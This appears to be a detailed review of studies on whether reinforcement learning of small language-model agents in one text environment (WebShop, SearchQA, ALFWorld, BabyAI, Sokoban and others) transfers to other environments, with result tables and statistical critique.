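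No large laboratory appears to have published an equivalent comparison in 2026. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) credits training across many domains with producing general agent skills, but this claim is about breadth and doesn't compare kinds of training. The closest counterpart is Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which reports that RL on about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

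This seems to contradict DeepSeek's finding, and the larger amount of coding training might explain the difference. But Xiaomi gives these results only in a chart, and it's unclear what training produced them. Xiaomi attributes the gains to coding RL in the caption, but in the text it describes training on a diverse set of environments that also includes search and function calling. If the model was also trained on those tasks, its gains on them would not be transfer from coding.

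DeepSeek and Xiaomi both trained directly on search tasks rather than relying on transfer from other tasks to produce a good search agent. DeepSeek used 50,275 search tasks, more than eleven times its number of general tool tasks, and Xiaomi used 150,000. Xiaomi also trained separate specialist models for search, coding and general tool use before combining their skills in one model, because improving one ability often made another worse.

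## Five environments tested against one another

DeepSeek and Xiaomi trained on many kinds of task at once, so it is hard to tell which training produced which gain. Xi and colleagues isolated the effect of each kind by training a separate copy of the base model in each of five environments and testing every copy in all five. One environment is a search task, so the results show how training in the other four affects search and how search training affects performance in those four.

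They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained them with GRPO.

### The environments

All five environments work through text. Four of them appear in a collection from *AgentGym*, an earlier paper by the same group (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024). The group later added a search environment.

- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop. The model gets a request, such as a black swimsuit in medium for under 30 dollars, and has to search, click and buy.
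- **SearchQA** asks factual questions. The model can search for evidence or submit an answer.
- **TextCraft** uses recipes from the game Minecraft. The model collects ingredients and combines them to make a target item. *ADaPT* (2023), which introduced the game, adds up to ten irrelevant recipes to each task as distractors.
- **ALFWorld** is the simulation of household chores. One task is to heat an apple and put it in the bin.
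- **BabyAI** is a grid of rooms where the model has to reach or pick up a coloured object. After every step, the environment lists the actions that are valid at that point.

SearchQA is closer to BFCL's web search than the other four environments are, but it is simpler. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew SearchQA's 400 test questions from seven existing datasets, some of which need several facts per answer. In the version that *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the search covers a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns passages directly, so the model never has to open a long web page or deal with a failed request.

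### Results for the 7-billion-parameter model

The columns show where the model trained and the rows show where Xi and colleagues tested it. Held-in scores are in bold.

| Tested in | No training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | **86.50** | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | **46.12** | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
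| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | **80.88** | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | **92.00** | 28.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | **88.79** |
| Held-in gain | – | +57.91 | +14.93 | +47.25 | +65.44 | +21.79 |
| Mean held-out gain | – | +4.75 | +5.91 | +6.65 | +3.13 | −3.23 |

The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models gained between about 15 and 79 points in the environments they were trained on, and the smaller model made the largest gain, in ALFWorld. In environments they were not trained on, the smaller model gained an average of only 3.32 points and the larger one 3.44. The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in its training environments, so about 8% of the improvement carried over to other environments.

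Much of that 8% comes from one test. BabyAI scores rose by between 6 and 13 points whatever the model trained on, and without them the average held-out gain falls from 3.44 points to 1.65. The way BabyAI awards points may explain some of the rise. In *AgentGym*, a successful attempt earns less the more steps it takes. Liu and Sjoqvist, in *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, give the reward for reaching the goal at step $t$ of a possible $T$ as

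$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

With a limit of 30 steps, a model that reaches the goal at step 25 earns 0.25, and one that reaches it at step 5 earns 0.85. Xi and colleagues evidently used a graded score too, since their BabyAI results don't correspond to whole numbers of successes. A model could therefore gain several points by reaching goals in fewer steps, without completing any task it used to fail.

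The individual results also vary widely around the averages. The 20 score changes in held-out environments range from a loss of 18.34 points to a gain of 18.48, and five are losses. In their original abstract, Xi and colleagues call transfer to unseen environments "weaker" than transfer to harder tasks in the same environment. In the ICML version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, they call it "unstable", which describes the table better.

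### Search scores after training on other tasks

The SearchQA row bears most directly on whether training on other agent tasks improves search. From a base score of 31.19, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.09 points after training in WebShop and 1.00 after TextCraft, but lost 1.60 after ALFWorld and 1.78 after BabyAI. The four changes average −0.07 points.

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. With 400 questions, the standard error is up to 2.3 points for each score and up to 3.3 for the difference between two independent scores, so a true gain of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. But a gain from any of the four environments as large as the 13 or 14 points that Llama made on BFCL's web search would have been obvious.

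Search was also hard to improve by direct practice. Training in SearchQA raised the SearchQA score by only 14.93 points, the smallest held-in gain in the table. *AgentGym-RL* similarly found large gains in simulated worlds with clear rules and more moderate gains in search and web navigation. The paper suggests that noisy search results make it harder to learn by trial and error which strategies work.

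The score also depends heavily on the test set-up. *AgentGym-RL* measured the same 7-billion-parameter base model at 18.75% on its 400 search questions, more than 12 points below Xi and colleagues' figure. That gap is far larger than any change that training in another environment produced. The two papers may have used different prompts, turn limits or scoring.

Practice at search can transfer to other search tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) used RL to train search agents in fictional worlds, where they could learn no useful facts about the real world. The agents' scores on three question sets that use real Wikipedia articles rose to roughly 1.7 times the base model's. Search scores can evidently rise substantially without new knowledge, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why the SearchQA scores hardly moved.

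### From search to shopping

Transfer in the opposite direction was much stronger. Training in SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, from 28.59 to 47.07, and the smaller model's by 7.67 points. The larger gain is almost four times its standard error, even under the least favourable assumptions. It is about a third of what the model gained by training directly in WebShop.

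Xi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two tasks, since both require the model to write a query and pick the useful part out of a long result. In their example, a shopping task, the base model pastes the whole request into the search bar, gets many irrelevant products and chooses one from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right item.

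The ALFWorld-trained model did not show the same habit on a SearchQA question. It repeated nearly identical searches and kept getting the same results. The SearchQA-trained model also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific until it found the answer. These two examples illustrate query refinement, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often it determined whether a model succeeded.

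WebShop training barely helped with SearchQA, possibly because a shopper can often succeed with one good query followed by careful clicking, whereas a hard factual question may take several queries that build on one another. Similarity between tasks doesn't explain why the transfer was so one-sided, because transfer between similar tasks can run both ways. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six social environments, training on either of two price-negotiation tasks raised the score on the other, from 0.174 to 0.491 in one direction and from 0.318 to 0.502 in the other.

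Xi and colleagues also trained models in two environments in succession. A model trained in ALFWorld (household chores) and then TextCraft (crafting) scored 50.31 on WebShop, higher than the model trained only in SearchQA. Neither ALFWorld nor TextCraft involves a search engine, so better searching can't be the only way to raise the WebShop score. The base model may have had more basic problems on WebShop, such as losing track of the request or not completing the purchase, which several kinds of training could fix.

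Other two-stage results do support a small connection between shopping and search. Of the twelve two-stage models never trained in SearchQA, the six trained in WebShop at either stage averaged 2.4 points above the base model on SearchQA, while the other six scored almost exactly the same as the base model. The difference is small and all the models answered the same questions, but it is consistent with the 2.09-point gain after WebShop training alone.

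But search training lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.56 to 16.75, a drop of more than two standard errors. A team that tested only WebShop might have concluded that search training makes a model a better agent in general.

### Did BabyAI's action lists cause the loss in WebShop?

The largest drop in the table came after training on BabyAI, when the WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's lists of valid actions. A model that always sees its options can learn to choose from the list instead of working out what it can do, and then struggle when there is no list.

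WebShop's prompt could make such a habit especially harmful. According to the prompt in *AgentGym*, every turn will bring a list of available actions, and the model may click only on something in that list. But the sample page printed with the prompt has no separate list, only the page's text, so a model that had learned to look for a labelled list might well go wrong.

However, if training in BabyAI made models generally dependent on lists of valid actions, it should have lowered other scores more than Xi and colleagues found. TextCraft gives the model recipes at the start but doesn't list the valid actions at every step, yet the BabyAI-trained model's score there rose by 5.62 points. Its ALFWorld score rose by 1.57 points. A model trained first in SearchQA and then in BabyAI scored 44.36 on WebShop, only 2.71 points lower than before the BabyAI training.

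Liu and Sjoqvist tested the explanation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only a few fixed examples of valid actions in the prompt. The success rates below come from 50 BabyAI tasks and 80 ALFWorld games.

| Training | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| With list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
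| Without list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

The two trained models did equally well, and removing the list at test time hurt them less than it hurt the base model. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld didn't help either. Liu and Sjoqvist conclude that the model learned to act on the nearest plausible object, a strategy suited only to BabyAI, and that the list isn't the cause of poor transfer.

This result is useful but doesn't rule out Xi and colleagues' explanation. An ALFWorld score of 0.013 is one success in 80 games, which is too low to detect harm. The BabyAI gain was only 5 points, so the training may have been too weak to create a strong habit. Most importantly, the loss that Xi and colleagues were explaining occurred in WebShop with a larger model, and Liu and Sjoqvist didn't test WebShop. Repeating their comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model and adding WebShop would be a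 much better test.

### Strict checks and unhelpful feedback

Some environments were harder to transfer to, whichever environment the model was trained in. TextCraft scores rose after training in every other environment, by 4.2 points on average, and BabyAI scores rose by 10.6. ALFWorld scores fell by 1.4 points on average, and SearchQA scores didn't change. Xi and colleagues suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI need less background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA check actions strictly and give little feedback when something goes wrong.

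ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens." This message doesn't indicate whether the model used the wrong name, tried an impossible action or is standing in the wrong place. In one of Liu and Sjoqvist's games, their trained model is asked to heat an apple, but it finds none in the fridge and picks up a potato. It then tries to put the potato in the microwave and to cool it, both without effect. By this point it is calling the fridge a "refrigerator", a name that ALFWorld doesn't accept, and no message reveals the mistake.

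This explanation fits ALFWorld better than SearchQA. SearchQA has only two actions, searching and answering, so there are few ways to choose an invalid one. A model can also write a valid query and still get useless passages, or stop searching too early. Rerunning the ALFWorld tests with more informative error messages would show how much of its difficulty comes from the feedback. Lu and colleagues made a similar change to BFCL's messages during training.

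### How the trained models failed

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight types of error. The most widespread was confirmation bias, in which a model becomes sure of an answer and doesn't check it. It accounted for more than 10% of the errors in every setting.

In SearchQA, guessing or inventing an answer accounted for 23.8% of the errors made by models trained in that environment and 21.2% of those made by models trained in other environments. Training in SearchQA reduced the number of errors, but not the share that were guesses. If the percentages apply to the 7-billion-parameter models, guesses fell only from about 15% of all attempts to 13%. Practice at search, with a reward for correct answers, did little to stop the model from answering without evidence. Such a reward may even encourage guessing, since a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-supported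 answer.

The difference is clearer in WebShop, where contradicting or forgetting earlier steps made up 4.3% of the errors of models trained there and 21.9% of the errors of models trained elsewhere. A model might repeat a search it has already done or forget which products it has looked at. Xi and colleagues interpret these errors as difficulty picking out important information from a lot of text. That difficulty would matter on BFCL's web search without snippets, where the model has to read long pages.

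The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether training in other environments made these errors more common or just failed to fix them. A language model also judged why each attempt failed, and the categories overlap. For example, an agent that becomes confident in a guess could count as either guessing or confirmation bias.

### Training in two environments in succession

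Xi and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment followed by another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. They tested whether the second round of training would erase what the model had learned in the first, and whether the first would help with the second.

Training in a second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2.0 points on average. WebShop scores fell by at most 1.42 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell 9.25 points after SearchQA training but stayed more than twice the base model's.

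There is less evidence that training in the first environment helped with the second. Xi and colleagues describe the final scores in the second environment as matching or exceeding those from training there alone. In their table, the two-stage model scored higher in 5 of the 20 pairs and lower in 15, with an average shortfall of 2.3 points. All four models trained in another environment before SearchQA scored between 38.84 and 44.66 on it, below the 46.12 of the model trained only in SearchQA. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that training in another environment first helped the model learn to search.

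Training in a second environment also added little transfer to unseen ones. The two-stage models gained an average of 3.8 points in the three environments each had not seen, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. This is a fairer test of breadth than the earlier comparison between EnvFactory and AWM, because all the models start from the same base and take the same tests. But two environments are very few, and hundreds might have a different effect.

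The order of training sometimes made a large difference. After training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, the model scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft and 10.00 points higher on ALFWorld than after the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an easy environment to a hard one works as a curriculum. But the model scored 10.65 points lower on WebShop after the easy-to-hard order. The difference was even larger for another pair. The model scored 76.34 on BabyAI after training on WebShop and then ALFWorld, but 49.65 after the reverse order.

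Differences this erratic could partly come from chance variation between training runs, since Xi and colleagues appear to have trained each sequence only once.

### Training in all five

Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or with all the tasks randomly mixed. The two methods reached similar scores, and the order of the environments had little effect on the final result. However, performance on ALFWorld and SearchQA declined somewhat during the longer sequences.

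This is encouraging for anyone who wants one model to handle several known tasks, but it isn't evidence of transfer to a new task, because the model was trained on every task in the test. If it does well at SearchQA, the obvious reason is that the training mixture included SearchQA questions.

To test whether training on a mixture of environments transfers to a new one, a team could train on WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld and BabyAI together and then test on SearchQA. The two-stage results suggest that the gain would be small, since the twelve models without SearchQA training gained 1.2 points on average and 5.62 at most, but they don't show the effect of training on all four environments together.

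### How far the results apply to function calling

Xi and colleagues used small models from 2024, one RL algorithm and mostly default training settings. A larger or newer model might transfer more because it can already search and plan, or less because it makes fewer basic mistakes for training to correct. Liu and colleagues also found performance losses after RL in a different set of environments, so the uneven results are not limited to these five.

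The bigger limitation is that none of the training used function-calling data. The models wrote short text commands, such as `search[...]` and `click[...]`, that were specific to each environment. A dataset like FunReason-MT's contains many different functions, and its hidden steps might teach a model to look for missing information in a way that crafting and household tasks don't.

The separate commands also help because they remove much of the format overlap that makes Llama's gains on BFCL's web search hard to interpret. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training on tasks other than search shared far less with the search test, and the search score did not change. Format may not fully explain the lack of improvement, because the tasks also differed more in content. Comparing the Environment Tuning or HardGen version of Llama with the original Llama on SearchQA would show how much of the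 web search gain carries over outside BFCL.

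## Four environments in which training lowered scores elsewhere

Xi and colleagues found small average gains in environments where their models had not trained. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta ran a similar experiment with a Llama model, and nearly all of its scores in untrained environments fell. Both studies used WebShop and ALFWorld, so the choice of tasks can't fully explain the different results.

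Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld), then tested it in the others. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory. One of its tasks is to use a battery, wires and light bulbs to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, then put the substance in a blue box if it does or an orange box if it doesn't.

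Each run lasted 150 steps. Every score after training is an average over twelve saved models, the last four from each of three seeds.

### Two starting checkpoints

Untrained Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had little room to fall and would have hidden any harm from training in other environments. Twenty steps of RL in WebShop raised its success rate there to 34.4%, and the team used the resulting model, Checkpoint V1, as one starting point.

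RL alone did not work in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues made a second starting point, Checkpoint V2, using SFT on expert demonstrations. To preserve the other skills, they mixed in V1's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop tasks, including failed ones. The ratio of SciWorld to ALFWorld to WebShop steps was 19:3:1. V2 succeeded in 18.0% of SciWorld tasks.

V1 gained almost all its WebShop skill from 20 steps of RL, so a drop in its WebShop score mostly means that it forgot something it had recently learned. It had no training in ALFWorld, so a drop there means that it lost an ability Llama already had.

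### Held-out scores after training

All scores below are success rates in per cent. Held-in scores are in bold.

| Start and RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, no further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 + ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| V1 + WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| V1 + Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| V2, no further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
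| V2 + ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| V2 + WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| V2 + Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| V2 + SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All twelve held-out scores fell when training started from V2, by 4.4 points on average. When it started from V1, four of the six fell and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less, but the drops were much larger. ALFWorld training cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%, and Sokoban training cut it to 15.0%. More WebShop training cut the ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%.

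The losses from V2 in all twelve comparisons are less certain than they look. All eight starting scores match whole numbers of successes out of 128, so each probably comes from a single test of 128 attempts, with a standard error of 3 or 4 points in most cases. Every model in a column is compared with the same starting score. If that score was high by chance, every loss in the column is overstated, so the twelve losses are closer to four independent comparisons. The team also chose the length of the SFT stage to balance scores well across these four environments, which favours a checkpoint that happened to test well.

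By this estimate, the average loss from V2 is about two standard errors, and no single loss reaches two standard errors. The three largest drops from V1 are each more than three standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain them.

### Information in the observations and length of the plan

Some training environments did less harm than others. To compare them, Liu and colleagues ranked the models on each test, leaving out any that had trained on it. The best model ranked 1, and models less than half a point apart tied. A model's ranking score is the sum of its ranks, so the best possible score from V2 is 3.

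They propose two causes. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured as the average number of characters per observation. The other is planning complexity, which they measured as the average number of steps V2 took over 128 attempts, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Trained in, from V2 | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Failure rate of V2 | Held-in gain | Mean held-out loss | Ranking score |
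|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 82.0% | 20.2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 85.9% | 35.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 61.7% | 28.7 | 4.7 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 78.1% | 60.6 | 6.7 | 8 |

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which have long observations and long attempts, lowered scores elsewhere the least. WebShop has long observations but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has short observations. The team argues that an agent keeps more of its general ability if it is trained to pick out what matters from a lot of text and to plan many steps ahead.

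Four environments are too few to support the abstract's claim that both properties are strongly correlated with generalisation. The rank correlation with the ranking score is 0.4 for observation length and 0.6 for attempt length. If the environments were ordered at random, the chance of a correlation at least that high would be 9 in 24 for observation length and 5 in 24 for attempt length. Later in the paper, the team calls the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

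Both measures partly reflect things other than what they are meant to capture. In the printed Sokoban example, the observation lists 23 wall squares, each with its coordinates. A 6×6 grid would show the same position in 36 symbols, so the character count depends on notation as well as information. The step count depends heavily on how often V2 failed, because each failure counts as 50 steps. The environments rank in the same order by steps per attempt as by failure rate, so "planning complexity" may mean little more than difficulty for this model.

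The size of the held-in gain fits the ranking better than either property, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Perhaps models lose more elsewhere when training changes them more. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer in Sokoban and SciWorld. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the held-in gain from V2 had grown to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6, but the average held-out loss was 4.7 points, less than ALFWorld's 6.7. The held-in gain is therefore not the whole explanation, but it probably matters somewhat, since the average loss after SciWorld training grew from 2.2 points to 4.0 when the team extended that run from 150 steps to 240.

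Training in a more realistic environment doesn't seem to prevent lower scores elsewhere. Among the models that started from V2, the one trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, scored 13.0% in SciWorld, while the one trained on ALFWorld's realistic household chores scored 10.0%. The difference is small, but there is no sign that ALFWorld's greater resemblance to SciWorld helped.

### Adding irrelevant text to observations

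Liu and colleagues inserted irrelevant text during training because observations are easy to lengthen, while the amount of planning a task needs is hard to change without changing the task. They kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, they added sentences about objects unrelated to the task, such as a greasy jar or a cracked plate. They added advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop pages, and placed unreachable objects outside the walls in Sokoban.

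Starting from V1, the team added about 300 tokens of extra text (roughly 25 sentences) to each ALFWorld observation, but only 30 tokens in WebShop and 80 in Sokoban, because too much extra text makes a task hard to learn. According to the paper's appendix, V1 runs had the extra text in every attempt and V2 runs had it in half of them.

The team measured the effect as a percentage change in the total held-out score:

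$$\Delta_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{\sum_{e}\left(G_{\text{text}}(e) - G_{\text{plain}}(e)\right)}{\sum_{e} G_{\text{plain}}(e)} \times 100\%$$

Here $G_{\text{text}}(e)$ and $G_{\text{plain}}(e)$ are the success rates in held-out environment $e$ after training with and without the added text. The table shows average held-out success rates, and the last column is the result of applying the formula to the paper's raw scores.

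| Start and RL training | Before RL | After plain RL | After RL with added text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 + ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 | +20% |
| V1 + WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 | +22% |
| V1 + Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 | +30% |
| V2 + ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | +7% |
| V2 + WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 | +33% |
| V2 + Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 | +6% |

The published percentages match this calculation for V2 but not for V1. The paper's table lists 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, and its text gives 7.0% for V1 with ALFWorld, which is the V2 figure. All versions of the figures show that the added text helped.

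The added text made the held-out losses smaller, but every average in the table is still below its value before RL, and only one of the fifteen individual held-out scores ended above its starting point. The change of +33%, for example, means that a model dropped from 18.0% to 17.7% instead of to 13.3%. The added text reduced the gain in the training environment by at most 4 points.

Liu and colleagues take these results as causal evidence that rich observations preserve general ability. The experiment shows that this kind of training text helps, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation of why the environments differ. If ALFWorld does the most harm because its observations are short, it should benefit most from longer ones. But it had the smallest improvement of the three from V1 and nearly the smallest from V2, despite receiving far more added text.

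The model may instead have learned from the clutter to ignore irrelevant information. The biggest improvements over V1 were in WebShop, where the pages are full of irrelevant products. WebShop scores rose from 15.2% to 23.8% after ALFWorld training and from 15.0% to 24.8% after Sokoban training, but Sokoban scores fell slightly. This skill could also help a function-calling model read long web pages. Adding irrelevant fields to the tool results in its training data would be an easy way to test this.

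### SFT warm-up and written reasoning

V1 and V2 also provide a rough test of how SFT before RL affects transfer. The SFT data covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld but not Sokoban. The percentages below are changes relative to the starting checkpoint's score.

| RL training → test | Test environment in the SFT data? | From V1 | From V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban → WebShop | Yes | −56% | −11% |
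| ALFWorld → WebShop | Yes | −56% | −20% |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | Yes | −58% | −22% |
| Sokoban → ALFWorld | Yes | −21% | −9% |
| ALFWorld → Sokoban | No | +12% | −30% |
| WebShop → Sokoban | No | +2% | −36% |

The paper's main results list WebShop scores of 15.2% and 30.5% after ALFWorld training, but its own version of this comparison lists 10.8% and 17.8%. The second pair are probably copying errors, because the paper also lists them as ALFWorld scores of WebShop-trained models. The percentages above use the main results.

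SFT seems to have protected scores in the environments it covered, even though WebShop steps made up only about 4% of the mixture and came from the model's own unfiltered attempts. But V1 and V2 differ in more than one way. V1 learned WebShop through brief RL training, and skills learned that way might be unusually easy to lose.

The apparent drop on Sokoban is less certain. From V2, the score fell by 4.3 and 5.1 points, each between 1 and 1.5 standard errors, and the percentage declines look large mainly because the starting score was only 14.1%. Even so, Liu and colleagues are right to recommend a broad SFT mixture when the model's later tasks are unknown. A team training on function calls could add some of the base model's own web search and memory attempts to the training data. That might prevent losses such as FunReason-MT's on the vector store, though BFCL's web search and memory tests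 would then no longer be held out.

The team also ran RL with written reasoning switched off, so the model acted without first thinking in text. Reasoning did not reliably raise the held-in score, but models trained without it did worse in unfamiliar environments. This makes sense if models can handle familiar tasks by habit but need to reason through unfamiliar ones. However, the team also switched reasoning off during testing, which could explain part of the difference. Testing the starting checkpoints without reasoning would show how large that part is.

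### Two studies with opposite results

The two studies' averages cover different tests, so the fairest comparison is between the two pairs of environments the studies share. Each figure is the change in score, in points.

| Training → test | Qwen 3B (Xi) | Qwen 7B (Xi) | Llama V1 (Liu) | Llama V2 (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld → WebShop | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |

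With 200 test tasks in each environment, the smaller Qwen model's 9.9-point gain in ALFWorld is the only one of the four Qwen changes that is clearly larger than chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's results are compatible with no transfer. V1's large loss is the main result that needs explaining.

V1's brief WebShop training could explain much of its loss there. In the closest comparison from Xi and colleagues' study, a Qwen model was trained in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 85.99. That model was trained in WebShop until its score stopped improving, whereas V1 had only 20 steps, and a half-learned skill may be much easier to overwrite. This can't explain V1's 15-point drop in ALFWorld, though, because V1 hadn't been trained there.

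The choice of base model may also help explain the lower scores. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. The models differ in instruction tuning as well as family, since only the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned. Still, the result shows that the same training data can help one model and harm another.

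Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely and suppresses the rest, but it keeps the base model's preferences among those that survive. If $S$ is the set of strategies that training favours and $M$ is the set that works on a new task, the chance of picking a working strategy after training is

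$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)}$$

where $P_0$ stands for the base model's probabilities. Suppose that training favours strategies A and B, and that a new task requires B or C. One model starts with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, and spends the rest on strategies that never work. It picks a working strategy half the time before training and 67% of the time afterwards (0.4 / 0.6). Another starts with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. It also begins at one half, but it ends at 33% (0.2 / 0.6), because it relied on C and training removed it.

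The theory assumes that training runs to completion, and this version assumes that a working strategy always produces a right answer. Cheng and colleagues also tested mostly reasoning problems rather than multi-step agents, so the theory is only a possible explanation for Llama's lower scores. It is consistent with the idea that Llama and Qwen could start with similar ALFWorld scores but respond differently to the same training.

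But not every kind of RL lowers Llama's scores on other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 13 or 14 points on BFCL's web search after training with HardGen, Environment Tuning or RODS. Those tests share much of their format with the training, which may be why the scores rose.

Whether transfer is positive or negative can also depend on the training environment. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained in the Marketplace environment scored 0.838 there, and its average score in five other environments stayed about the same. Training the same model in the Calendar environment lowered its average elsewhere by 0.060, and its score in a job interview task fell from 0.479 to 0.311. Differences like these could explain part of the gap between the two studies' overall averages, but not their opposite results on the pairs they share.

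The versions of WebShop and ALFWorld differ too, in ways that could matter:

- **History.** Xi and colleagues gave the model everything that had happened so far. In Liu and colleagues' printed prompts, it sees only the last one or two observations and actions.
- **Length of replies.** In the Llama runs, a reply could have 1,024 tokens in WebShop but only 512 in ALFWorld. If WebShop training made the model reason at greater length, ALFWorld might have cut off some replies before they reached an action.
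- **Scoring.** The Llama study counts complete successes. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit in WebShop, so their score could rise even if the model bought no more exactly correct products.
- **Action lists.** All four of the Llama study's environments list the valid actions or action types at every step. Among Xi and colleagues' environments, only BabyAI did. The Llama models therefore lost ability even though the tests offered the same kind of help as the training.

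The number of training steps and the averaging are less likely to explain the opposite results. Xi and colleagues don't report how many RL steps they used or whether they repeated runs with different seeds, so some of their individual gains could be luck. Averaging over twelve saved models makes the Llama results steadier, but it wouldn't turn a gain into a 15-point loss. Training length could matter if a model improves elsewhere at first and then declines. Scores from every saved model would show whether that happens.

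Swapping the models between the two set-ups would test whether the base model or the set-up caused the loss. A team could train untouched copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in WebShop, once with each study's software, and test all four resulting models in ALFWorld. The number of steps, the seeds and the scoring would have to match. If only Llama lost ability, and did so in both set-ups, the base model would be the likely cause. If both models lost ability in only one set-up, that would point to that set-up's prompts or limits. To test the role of half-learned skills, the team could then train one copy of Qwen in WebShop for 20 steps and another until it stopped improving, continue training both in ALFWorld, and compare how much of its WebShop gain each kept.
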